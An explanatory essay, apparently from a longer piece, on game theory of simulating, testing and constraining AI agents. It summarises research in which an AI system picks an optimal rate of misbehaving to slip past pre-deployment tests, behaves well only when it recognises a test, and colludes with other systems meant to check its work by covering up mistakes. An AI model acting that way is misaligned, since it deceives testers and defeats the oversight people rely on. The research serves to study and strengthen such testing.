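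Bob has to give up the coin in a way that Alice can check before she decides whether to simulate. Sending a robot without a coin once isn't enough, because Alice knows that if she were about to simulate, he would gain 13.3 by switching to the 83.3% robot. He needs something harder to reverse, such as hardware with no random source, or a contract that makes him pay if she finds one.

Alice may still have doubts. In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. The robot must also be unable to tell a simulation from a real deal, or it could cooperate only when simulated. And Bob may be unwilling to show Alice code that contains trade secrets.

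How much Bob should be willing to sacrifice to give up the coin depends on the game. In the first trust game, the coin lowers his payoff by 20. With partial trust, it lowers his payoff by only 2.8, from 20 to 17.2, but it lowers Alice's by 14.2. If giving up the coin in this second game would expose secrets worth 5 to Bob, he would keep it, but Alice could pay him 10 to give it up and both would gain.

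In a game of pure conflict, Bob should keep the coin. The 2023 paper shows that in such a game, a player can never benefit from an opponent's option to simulate their exact act. In rock-paper-scissors, a robot without a coin loses every round that Alice simulates. The password is another reason to keep the coin. But the robot doesn't have to randomize everything it does. It could follow a fixed, published rule about repaying loans and still choose its passwords at random.

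### Testing an agent many times

In practice, someone who wants to know an agent's odds often has to estimate them from repeated tests, as a sampling predictor does. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a company that runs an AI system on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if it never misbehaves in a test. The system can't tell tests from real use, so it has to misbehave with the same probability, p, in both. In the simplest case it gains only from misbehaving in real use, and it gets the most by maximizing

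(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p.

The system's best probability of misbehaving, p, is 1/1001. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it misbehaves about ten times in 10,000 uses. So the tests would usually catch such a system, and would also make it behave well almost always.

If the system values each use in which it behaves at even 1/1001 of what it gains by misbehaving, its best choice becomes never to misbehave (p = 0). The company's tests are a much stronger check than Alice's simulation because the company refuses any system that has failed even once, while Alice would accept a robot that defected one time in six.

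A few tests have less effect. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. With these payoffs, the agent's best strategy is to behave well only about 55% of the time.

Testers may also find it hard to stick to their plans. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that a tester who commits to a plan can detect misaligned systems, or control their behavior, as reliably as she likes by running enough tests. Without commitment, tests can still detect misaligned systems, but only if the system can't remember whether it has already been tested. If it can recognize a test, it can behave well during the test and do as it likes afterwards,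 so the tester learns nothing from even a thousand tests about how it is likely to behave in real use.

### Constraints that other people can see

A person can also make an agent trustworthy by choosing one that cannot defect. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who use AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. Some people are selfish, while others like to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Each person chooses either an AI that can only cooperate or one that can cooperate or defect, and the other player can see which.

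The constrained AI lets cooperative people show that they will cooperate, so they can work together even when they are too rare for trusting strangers to be worthwhile. But selfish people can also see the constraint and exploit it, so they earn more and become more common until nobody wants the constrained AI.

Ao and Wu also consider a constraint that occasionally fails and lets the user defect. As long as failures are rare, cooperative people still cooperate, so the user keeps their trust and sometimes gets to defect. Like Bob's 99% robot, this benefits the individual user. The occasional failures also keep the constrained AI in use for longer as cooperative people become rarer, which gives selfish people more time to exploit it and spread.

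The outcome can be better if people are able to refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI. One equilibrium is then for everyone to choose the constrained AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't. In that equilibrium, selfish and cooperative people earn the same, so selfishness no longer spreads. Other equilibria still favor selfish people.

Agents that can predict each other may also cooperate when other people would rather they didn't. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after being given anything from no information about each other to each other's full source code. In their experiments, more information led to more cooperation. They are concerned about AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work but could cooperate by covering up each other's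 mistakes. Someone who relies on such checks might prefer the systems to know less about each other, even though the systems would do better if they knew more.
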